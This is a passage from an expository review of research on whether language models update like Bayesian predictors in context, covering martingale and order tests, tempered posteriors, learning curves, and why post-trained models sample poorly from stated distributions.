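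The researchers then shifted the internal vectors at the last ten positions from the current posterior to a different one. The model's forecasts moved to those implied by the new posterior, especially when the researchers changed the final third of the layers. These forecasts were about as accurate for the new posterior as the unmodified model's were for the original. Inserting a random posterior did not move the forecasts towards the target.

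This is the best evidence so far for claim 5, with two reservations. Changing the posterior also changes the next-token forecast that the vector contains, and the change in forecast alone could cause the effect. Balcells and colleagues separated the two and found that they could change the rest of the posterior and read it in later layers, but they could not establish whether that part affects later predictions. The models' forecasts were also well short of ideal. In a typical case, Qwen3.5-9B was only about as accurate as a predictor that uses the last four or five letters.

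The evidence is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for similar patterns without choosing the source in advance, and only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

### Many training tasks can produce a different prior

The log-loss derivation implies that if training includes only certain tasks, the best predictor gives every other task a prior probability of zero, which seems to limit in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers are limited in this way.

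Suppose the only training tasks are the lines y = x and y = -x, with noise of variance 0.25, and a prompt gives the point x = 1, y = 2. A Bayesian whose prior contains only those two lines estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, and would still do so after any number of further points from a steeper line. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior is a bell curve over all slopes, centred on zero. It estimates 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 from this point and approaches 2 with more points from the line y = 2x.

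The experiment used eight slopes per task instead of one, with up to 16 examples in each prompt. The researchers varied the number of training tasks. With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian predictor for those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its answers moved towards ridge regression. It became much better on new tasks than the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks, though its loss on the training tasks was slightly higher.

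With up to 16,384 tasks, more training sequences per task moved the network towards the training-task Bayesian, but with 32,768 or more they moved it towards ridge regression. The two answers still differed clearly at 32,768 tasks, because that many tasks cover eight dimensions thinly. A grid with 32,768 points would have fewer than four values per dimension.

Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. The result therefore refutes the claim that a transformer always adopts the exact prior in its training data, but the transformer may still behave like a Bayesian with a different prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found a similar transition from a memorising to a generalising predictor in regression and in a task with balls and urns.

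The cause is less clear. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found no transition with up to eight tasks when it held the amount of data per task constant, so it attributes the transition to having less data per task. This fits the idea that a network memorises tasks only when it sees each one often enough. That idea doesn't easily explain why, above the threshold, more data moved Raventós and colleagues' networks away from memorising, though much longer training might have reversed this.

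The range of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), networks generalised far outside the training range once the training tasks covered a wide enough spread of directions, with a threshold angle of about 120 degrees.

### Prompts that no training source could produce

With a more extreme prompt, the posterior is undefined. Suppose the training data comes from two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The prompt "heads, tails" has zero probability under both, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0, but the network must still output a distribution. *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference* raises the general problem that two networks could match Bayes perfectly on prompts like those in training and behave differently on others.

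In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry and colleagues report small experiments with prompts of this kind. Their transformers could combine rules from training into new ones even where the posterior was undefined. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behaviour. One could still call the network Bayesian by adding the combined rules to the prior, but that prior would have to come from the architecture or the training algorithm, and the account would no longer predict which combinations a network can handle.

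The networks were also slower than a Bayesian to settle on one source. This resembles a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power a below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Tempering weakens the evidence, whereas sampler temperature acts on the final probabilities. For heads, heads, tails, the likelihoods favour the 0.8 coin by 4 to 1. With a = 0.5, the ratio becomes 2 to 1, so the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.667 instead of 0.8 and the forecast for heads is 0.6 instead of 0.68. Slower updating can help when none of the known sources is right, because an ordinary Bayesian may become certain of a wrong one.

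### Longer inputs can weaken the evidence

Prompts longer than those in training can produce a tempered posterior too. *Universal priors* gives a theorem and an experiment for transformers with neither positional encoding nor a causal mask. Attention weights add up to one, so such a network responds to the proportions of different inputs, not their number, and repeating the whole input leaves its answers unchanged.

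Suppose a network of this type is trained only on sequences of three tosses and is then given heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails. The six tosses should raise the posterior for the 0.8 coin to 0.94 and the forecast to 0.765. But the proportions of heads and tails are the same as before, so the network still gives 0.68. In effect, it raises the likelihood of the six tosses to the power 3/6. In general, the power is a = n/m for training length n and new input length m.

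The experiment compared trained networks with tempered Bayesian estimates for various values of a, and the closest match for each pair of lengths was at a value of about n/m. The formula does not directly apply to GPT models, because they have a causal mask and usually encode positions. The result still shows that a network can be almost perfectly Bayesian at one length and predictably underuse evidence at another.

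### A wrong prior or a wrong update?

Suppose a network trained on the two-bias coin gives heads a probability of 0.6 after heads, heads, tails, when the correct forecast is 0.68. The network could be using Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1, for which Laplace's formula gives 0.6. It could also have the right prior but temper the evidence with a = 0.5, which also gives 0.6.

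Ten more heads would separate these two explanations. Laplace's formula would then give 13/15, or 0.87, while the tempered forecast would stay just below 0.8. But someone could propose yet another prior to fit the new numbers. The exchangeability test avoids this problem, because it covers every prior over coins at once. Multiplying the forecasts along each sequence gives:

| Sequence | Uniform prior | Two biases, tempered evidence |
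|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, tails | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| heads, tails, heads | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| tails, heads, heads | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The tempered predictor fails the test because the probability it gives a sequence depends on the order of the tosses. Comparing only the forecasts for the fourth toss would not show this, because both predictors give 0.6 after each of the three sequences.

Another test compares a predictor's current forecast with the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probabilities it gives each outcome. For a Bayesian observing a coin, the two are always equal, which statisticians call the martingale property. After one head, the tempered predictor gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another head would raise this to 0.68, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.608, slightly above the current forecast.

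*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) also describes a way to estimate a network's implicit prior. The network generates many long sequences from an empty prompt, and the share of heads in each is a draw from the network's implicit prior. Starting from a prompt with some tosses instead gives draws from its implicit posterior. For a transformer trained on coins whose biases had a uniform prior, both closely matched the correct distributions. A network with an unexpected implicit prior would still be updating correctly if applying Bayes' rule to that prior gave its implicit posterior. Otherwise, the update itself would be wrong.

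## Do large language models update on data in the prompt as Bayes' rule requires?

A model trained on web text has an unknown prior, so a single forecast can't show whether it updates correctly. Researchers therefore look for patterns that hold under every reasonable prior, or fit a prior to the model's answers:

- If the tosses are independent, their order should not affect the forecast for the next one.
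- The forecasts should have the martingale property, even over many tosses that the model simulates itself.
- The model's uncertainty about the coin's bias should shrink at a known rate as the number of tosses grows.
- Some prior should reproduce the model's whole series of forecasts, and do so better than a non-Bayesian formula with as many adjustable numbers.

### The martingale property on a coin

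After heads, heads, tails, the forecast for the two-bias coin is 0.68. Suppose the predictor simulates the next toss from this forecast and treats the result as data. With probability 0.68 it simulates heads, and the forecast rises to 0.765. With probability 0.32 it simulates tails, and the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is

0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

A simulated toss contains no information about the real coin, so it should not move the forecast on average.

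The property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the tosses doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Any prior over coins guarantees this. Of two further tosses, the first lands heads in "heads, heads" and "heads, tails", and the second lands heads in "heads, heads" and "tails, heads". Since "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" are equally probable (both 0.16 here), heads is as probable on the second toss as on the first. The same argument applies to any later toss.

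Failing the martingale test is more informative than passing it. A predictor could start with a probability of 0.5 for heads, move to 0.6 if the first toss is heads or 0.4 if it is tails, and never change again. It would pass the test, but it would give heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.12 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.08. No prior over the coin's bias can produce that difference, because the two sequences contain the same number of heads. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes both the martingale test and the order test without learning anything from the tosses.

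### Coins, bell curves and patients

Falck and colleagues ran the martingale test on models available in 2024, including the base models GPT-3 (in two sizes), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and the post-trained models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To explain why the martingale property matters, Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial with 100 patients in which the company has results for 50 and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the simulated patients change the expected success rate on average, the model has made up evidence. They call this "introspective hallucination".

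Each prompt listed between 20 and 100 observations and stated that they were independent. Some were tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Others were numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of -1, 0 or 1. A third set described patients, whose chance of having a disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without. The model then continued each list, usually 200 times.

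One statistic compared the first half of each continuation with the second half, which should have the same average. Another checked whether heads came up as often right after a simulated head as several tosses later. A model passed if its result fell within the range that a reference Bayesian produced under the same sampling procedure.

| Data | Continuations half as long as the data | Continuations twice as long |
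|---|---|---|
| Coin | Most models passed; GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 were the main exceptions | More frequent failures |
| Bell curve, mean 0 | Models often passed | Models generally failed |
| Bell curve, mean -1 | All but GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test | Models generally failed |
| Patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed | Not tested |

GPT-3.5 passed the test on normally distributed data, but this is weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than it seems. Its simulated numbers had a variance of 0.71, whereas a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean would simulate numbers with a variance above 1.

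### What a long simulation can prove

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They also concede that nothing in a transformer's design enforces the martingale property, so a model could satisfy it only approximately. Small errors then accumulate, because after each error the model must continue from a sequence that contains it. If a model goes wrong with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one error in m steps is 1 - (1 - p)^m. With p = 0.01, this chance is 22% for 25 tosses and 63% for 100. In a further test with 1,000 simulated tosses, the open models drifted steadily towards one side of the coin.

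For this reason the researchers restricted their main tests to fairly short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on short lists of numbers and patients are better evidence against Bayesian updating than those on long runs of coin tosses, because a model that drifts over a hundred of its own simulated tosses might still respond correctly to a hundred tosses supplied by a user.

Falck and colleagues also estimated the forecasts from samples, which adds noise. Three runs of an open-weight model are enough to check one step exactly, without sampling. They give the forecast after the three tosses, after an extra head and after an extra tail. If those forecasts were 0.68, 0.80 and 0.55, the average of the last two, weighted by 0.68 and 0.32, would be 0.72 rather than 0.68, and the model would fail the check. Longer simulations still require samples, because the number of possible continuations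 doubles with every toss.

When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on similar data, 10,000 coin-flip sequences with randomly chosen biases, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks. The log-loss derivation predicts this kind of improvement, since the fine-tuning data came from a known prior over coins.

### How quickly uncertainty shrinks

For any reasonable prior, the standard deviation of the posterior over a coin's bias eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. For a fair coin, it is about 0.1 after 25 tosses and 0.05 after 100. Falck and colleagues estimated a model's uncertainty from how much the share of heads varied between its continuations of the same sequence.

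On the fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the required rate but did not match it exactly. GPT-3.5 was too certain after a few tosses and too uncertain after many. Too much certainty early suggests a strong prior near 0.5, but such a prior would also keep the uncertainty low later. A bad prior therefore can't easily explain both errors, so together they are the clearest sign in the coin experiments that the updating itself was wrong.

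GPT-3.5 did worse on the coin tests than the larger GPT-3. The models are similar, and post-training is a main difference between them, so Falck and colleagues suspect that it made GPT-3.5's behaviour less Bayesian. Comparing one pair of models can't confirm that post-training was the cause, particularly as OpenAI has not published every difference between them.

### What order effects cost

The review *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real language models only partially pass the martingale and exchangeability tests, and that their predictions depend on the order of examples in the prompt. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They argue that the more useful question is how much log loss the order effects cost. For a Bayesian forecast b and a model's forecast q_g under order g,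 they prove that

average over g of D(b, q_g) = D(b, average of q_g) + J

Here D is the KL divergence, and J is the extra loss from using one order instead of averaging the forecasts over many orders.

Suppose the correct forecast for heads is 0.68, and a model gives 0.74 when the tosses come in one order and 0.62 in another. The expected log loss of these forecasts is 0.013 and 0.011 bits above that of the correct forecast, an average of 0.012. Their mean is 0.68, so all of the excess loss comes from order effects. If the forecasts were 0.80 and 0.70, their mean would be 0.75, which still has an excess loss of 0.018 bits. Averaging removes the disagreement between orders but keeps any error they share, so a model need not be Bayesian even on average.

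The losses were small for coin tosses. After 256 tosses, post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction relative to a Bayesian forecaster. The researchers calculated these losses after mixing 1% of a 50:50 forecast into the models' forecasts. In other tasks, the loss from order effects varied widely. It was about 0.003 bits per question on MMLU with eight worked examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained documents to use as evidence, it was 0.014 bits per token for a Llama model and 0.15 for a Qwen model.

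Position information seems to cause much of the order effect. Chlon and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-7B base model and restarted the position numbers at each example, which reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21, but the model's log loss rose slightly, by 0.03 bits. They also trained small transformers on coin tosses and found that order effects vanished when the networks had no position encoding. These networks pooled all positions before making a forecast, so their design made them ignore order. A GPT model without position encoding would still have a causal mask, so order could affect its forecasts.

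A small loss after 256 tosses is also weak evidence for Bayesian updating, because by then a Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the raw frequency of heads. Chlon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with fewer tosses. After four tosses, the smaller Qwen model's order-averaged forecast diverged by 0.011 bits from a Bayesian forecast and by 0.145 bits from the raw frequency. But the raw frequency is a weak comparison, because it gives zero probability to any side that has not yet come up, and about half of these prompts had such a side. Laplace's formula did nearly as well as the reference Bayesian forecast, but it is also Bayesian, so that comparison only concerns the choice of prior. The study did not test a forecast that gives recent tosses more weight.

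### Do rising probabilities show Bayesian updating?

Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, apply the Bayesian account to all text generation. They imagine a table with a row of next-token probabilities for every possible prompt. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000^8,000 rows, so a model can only approximate it. They treat what the model has learned about similar prompts as the prior, the new prompt as the evidence, and the next-token distribution as the posterior.

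Dalal and Misra's main example is a prompt that gives familiar categories unfamiliar labels, such as "foo" for positive reviews. Suppose the model's prior for the label is equivalent to having seen ten earlier reviews, one of them labelled "foo". After ten positive reviews labelled "foo", the predicted probability of "foo" for the next one rises from 0.1 to (1 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.55. Dalal and Misra displayed a Llama model's token probabilities and found that they adapted gradually as the prompt included more examples.

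This is consistent with Bayesian updating, but a model that counted labels would show the same rise. The theory also assumes that if the vector for a prompt lies halfway between two others, its next-token distribution is the average of theirs. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption, because the last step of a transformer violates it. If one final vector gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.5, softmax gives 0.75 for the vector halfway between them, not the average of 0.70.

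### Biased coins and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read open models' probabilities directly and compared them with Bayesian forecasts toss by toss. They first used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly affected the base models, which generally still gave heads 60–80%. Post-trained models adjusted their probabilities more, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%.

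Example tosses worked better than descriptions. Three tosses clearly improved the forecasts, but even with 100, the forecasts did not fully match the coin's true bias. Larger models were no better, and in the Pythia family of base models, the largest, with 12 billion weights, was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

The researchers then used sequences of 100 tosses in which the coin's chance of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the forecasts, so they added a discount factor γ for old evidence. The modified Bayesian predictor keeps two counts, a for heads and b for tails. At each toss, it multiplies both by γ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its predicted probability of heads is a/(a + b).

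With γ = 1 and both counts starting at 1, this is Laplace's formula, which gives a 0.6 probability of heads after two heads and one tail in any order. With γ = 0.5, the probability is 0.44 after heads, heads, tails and 0.81 after tails, heads, heads. The total count can't grow beyond 1/(1 - γ), so with γ = 0.5 the forecast is never based on more than two tosses' worth of evidence.

| Model | Base: best-fit γ | Base: maximum evidence, in tosses | Post-trained: best-fit γ | Post-trained: maximum evidence, in tosses |
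|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. The discounts in the table suggest otherwise, because they would limit even the best model to about 11 tosses' worth of evidence, however long the prompt, whereas the effect of a poor prior fades as tosses accumulate. Post-training shortened the memory of two models and lengthened that of the third, so its effect is unclear.

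The coin's bias did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian who thought it might change would also give old tosses less weight. The discount could therefore reflect a reasonable prior. Since the researchers chose γ to fit each model, the close fit doesn't show whether the discount comes from such a prior or from faulty updating. The newer Qwen3.5-9B also made limited use of a long prompt in the experiment by Balcells and colleagues.

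### Larger models that update too much

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on coins that kept the same bias for all 100 tosses, and compared their forecasts with Laplace's formula. As evidence accumulated, the forecasts for different coins moved apart, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 1.

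The larger models' extreme forecasts may come from faulty updating, but post-training could also explain them. The models were prompted to predict the next flip, and rewarding correct guesses in post-training can push a forecast towards 0 or 1. Running the same test on the base versions of these models could separate the two explanations.

The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts depending on whether they saw all the tosses in one prompt or one toss per turn of a conversation. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a Bayesian would give the same forecast.

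In another test, the models saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict the user's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their rating forecasts. A Bayesian's forecasts would normally improve with better knowledge of the type.

### Bayesian learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a Bayesian formula to the curve that shows how a model improves as the prompt gains examples. In its simplest form, the model considers two possible tasks. The right task gives the correct answer a probability of P, and the wrong task gives it Q. Their prior probabilities are r and s. After n examples, the forecast for the correct answer is

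(r P^(Kn+1) + s Q^(Kn+1)) / (r P^(Kn) + s Q^(Kn))

K measures how much the model learns from each example. With P = 0.9, Q = 0.1, r = 0.2, s = 0.8 and K = 1, the forecast rises from 0.26 with no examples to 0.65 after one and 0.86 after two.

The researchers compared this formula with three non-Bayesian ones that have a similar number of adjustable values. They first trained small transformers on synthetic text like that of Xie and colleagues, with five sources, then fitted each formula to the first 5% of every curve and used it to predict the rest. Next, they fitted the formulas to complete curves from seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

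| Formula | Synthetic text, predicting the rest of the curve | Real models, fitting the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

On synthetic text, the Bayesian formula made the best predictions, and the priors it recovered were roughly equal for the five sources, as they were in the training data. It did no better than the other formulas on real models, where the true prior is unknown. Arora and colleagues say they have therefore not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

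Even a perfect fit would not settle whether the model updates as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers included K because examples differ in length and in how much information they contain. But setting K to 0.5 makes two examples count as one, which has the same effect as tempering the evidence, so a model that consistently underused its evidence could still fit the "Bayesian" curve perfectly.

### Teaching a model to update

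Further training may help a model that updates poorly. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained language models to imitate a program called the Bayesian Assistant. The program recommends flights to a user over five rounds. In each round it chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user then says which one they preferred. The program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

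Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without training in Bayesian reasoning often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn this reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined three versions of Gemma 2 9B from this project. On new conversations, the version trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant chose the same flight as the Assistant 84% of the time. The version trained on the users' true choices did so 69% of the time, and the version with neither training was close to the 33% expected by chance.

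Training on the program's recommendations works better than training on the correct answers, even though some of the recommendations are wrong. This is probably because each recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. In the first round, the user's true choice depends on preferences that no one could yet know, so it is a noisy training signal. With unlimited data, this noise would average out.

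The trained model's mistakes were also fairly Bayesian. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change its overall agreement with the program. This is a weaker test of order invariance than comparing individual forecasts, because forecasts that changed in opposite directions could cancel out.

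Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the posterior inside the model. Using probes, they found information about the user's preferences in the middle layers and replaced it with the pattern for a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. They scored how well the recommendations changed when the new preference called for it and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 0.77, while the one trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 token positions, since changing a single position in one layer had no effect.

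They also fed the preferences decoded by the probes into the program's own formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant, but from 69% to 78% for the other model. The first model was therefore already using nearly all of what it had inferred about the preferences, and most of its remaining errors came from inferring them imperfectly. This is good evidence that a model trained to update does so internally (claim 5), but it does not show that ordinary training on web text has the same effect.

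### Reasoning models

Apart from Qwen3.5-9B, the large models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tests covers a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such a model could count the tosses in its reasoning text, apply Laplace's formula and write down 0.6. It would then pass the order test even if the network's immediate forecast still depended on the order. Outside researchers would have to test closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra by collecting repeated answers or asking them to state probabilities.

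## Do repeated samples show what a model believes?

A researcher who can't see a closed model's probabilities can ask the model the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or ask it to state a probability. The two methods measure different things, though either result can look like the model's degree of belief.

### Three ways to ask about rain

Suppose a model's prompt contains a weather report that implies a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. We can ask about tomorrow in three ways, using a new chat each time:

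| Request | Ideal answers in 100 chats |
|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? Give your best guess. | "rain" 100 times |
| Simulate tomorrow's weather. | "rain" about 70 times, "dry" about 30 times |
| What is the chance of rain tomorrow? | "70%" 100 times |

The three rows are consistent. If the chance of rain is 70%, a model that always guesses "rain" is right 70% of the time, while one that guesses "rain" in 70% of chats and "dry" in the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. How often an answer appears therefore shows the model's forecast only if the model is told to answer at random according to that forecast and can do so.

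The token probability is a third quantity. For the best guess, the network should give the token "rain" a probability close to 1. The sample frequency will match this probability if the answer is a single token, the model doesn't reason first, and the sampler doesn't change the distribution.

A stated probability is also text, so the model assigns probabilities to its tokens. Asked for the chance of rain, the model might write "70%" with probability 0.6, "75%" with probability 0.3 and "65%" with probability 0.1. The 0.6 is the probability that the model writes "70%", not the probability that it rains.

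### Random numbers

Random numbers make a good test because the correct distribution is known. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) tested LLaMA base models with 7 to 65 billion weights, using a prompt that introduced a list of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and gave up to ten examples. The paper also tested Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest model.

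They compared two methods. In the first, they calculated the probability of each two-digit number as the next entry after a fixed prompt, which is equivalent to sampling infinitely many separate completions at temperature 1. In the second, the model wrote ten numbers in a row and could see its earlier ones.

Fresh completions were generally closer to uniform. Only the two largest models had less than 10% of the error of a randomly chosen distribution, and only with fresh completions and at least one example. Alpaca followed the format better than its base model but had a larger error.

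*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that newer models do better when they generate numbers in a list, because each new number can depend on the earlier ones, so the list as a whole can look right. The paper concludes that language models lack a working internal sampler, but they don't need one, because the sampler outside the network supplies the randomness. To simulate a 70% chance of rain, the network only has to give "rain" a probability of 0.7.

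### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Post-trained models often fail to sample from a distribution they are given. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3.

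A higher temperature could not fix this. On some targets, the top two logits differed by at least 14, which makes the first token at least about 1.2 million times as probable as the second. Turning that into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of at least about 16.5, but the API allowed at most 2. That temperature would also give thousands of irrelevant tokens a substantial share of the probability.

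Step-by-step instructions didn't help either. GPT-4o had to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose A or B. For the 70:30 target, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. Because all were below 0.7, following the rule correctly led it to answer A every time.

When the prompt stated no target, the models favoured particular numbers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered 47. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common number, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and on the 70:30 task its most common answer made up 77%. The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong as a claim about all post-trained models.

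A model's favourite option can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the options. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to choose randomly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" tended to choose "up". When the list began with "up" and "down" instead, they tended to choose "left" and "right".

Recognising a distribution is easier than sampling from it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 computer-generated coin tosses and asked whether each set came from a coin with a particular bias. The model was good at rejecting wrong biases, but when asked to simulate tosses with a given bias, it produced tosses that did not match that bias. A researcher who judged the model's knowledge of coins by its simulated tosses would underestimate that knowledge.

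The same problem affects simulated opinion surveys, in which a model answers questions in the role of many different people. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked each question 50 times. For 57% of the pairs of description and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. If 60% of the people who fit a description would agree with a statement, a model that always gives the most likely answer simulates 100% agreement.

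Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is 70:30 and the result is 100:0, the distance is 0.3. The average distance between the simulated people's answers and real survey results was 0.46. Asking once for the whole distribution reduced it to 0.22.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

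Post-training made sampling worse in every model family where Jang and colleagues could compare versions. On five simple distributions, the average distance from the target was about 0.2 for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen base models, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 respectively for their post-trained versions. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Training a Qwen base model further on code, without instructions, did not have this effect.

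One cause is that training on reward alone does nothing to keep a model's answers varied. Another, according to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, even when an unusual answer is just as good.

The formula for reward with a KL penalty shows the effect. The optimum multiplies each answer's base probability p0(x) by exp(r(x)/b). Suppose raters add a × ln p0(x) to the reward for familiarity. With the rest of the reward equal, the new probabilities are proportional to

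p0(x) × exp(a ln p0(x) / b) = p0(x)^(1 + a/b)

Two equally good jokes might have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated weight a was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

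This can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model's answers narrowed after supervised fine-tuning and, according to its developers' public description, it had no RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave them less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

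### Asking for a list with probabilities

To get more varied responses, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The most likely response to this request is a varied list, so a model that strongly favours its most likely response can still produce variety.

The next table gives their diversity scores, averaged over several models. A higher score means that the answers differ more in meaning.

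| Task | One answer at a time | List without probabilities | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement, between 59% and 89%, comes from asking for several answers at once in a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked about as well as just asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

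The stated probabilities also don't describe what the model would do if asked for one joke. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five direct requests all produced the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged. The model's list contained five other jokes, with stated probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

A list also isn't equivalent to a set of independent draws. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 draws at once, the proportions were close to the target, differing by an average distance of 0.03. But separate lists put the results in nearly the same order, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. These tosses are not exchangeable, so no prior over a coin's bias could explain them. When each list had only one draw, the original failure returned.

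### Do stated probabilities fit together?

Asking a model for a probability avoids the need for random draws, but the answers may not be coherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. For each of 12 pairs of weather conditions and 12 pairs of political events, they asked in separate prompts for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other.

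Probability theory requires certain sums of these answers to be zero. Two examples for rain and cold are

P(rain) + P(cold) - P(both) - P(either) = 0

P(rain) + P(cold without rain) - P(either) = 0

The models' errors had the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term were too high, and those with two extra plus terms were further off. Larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

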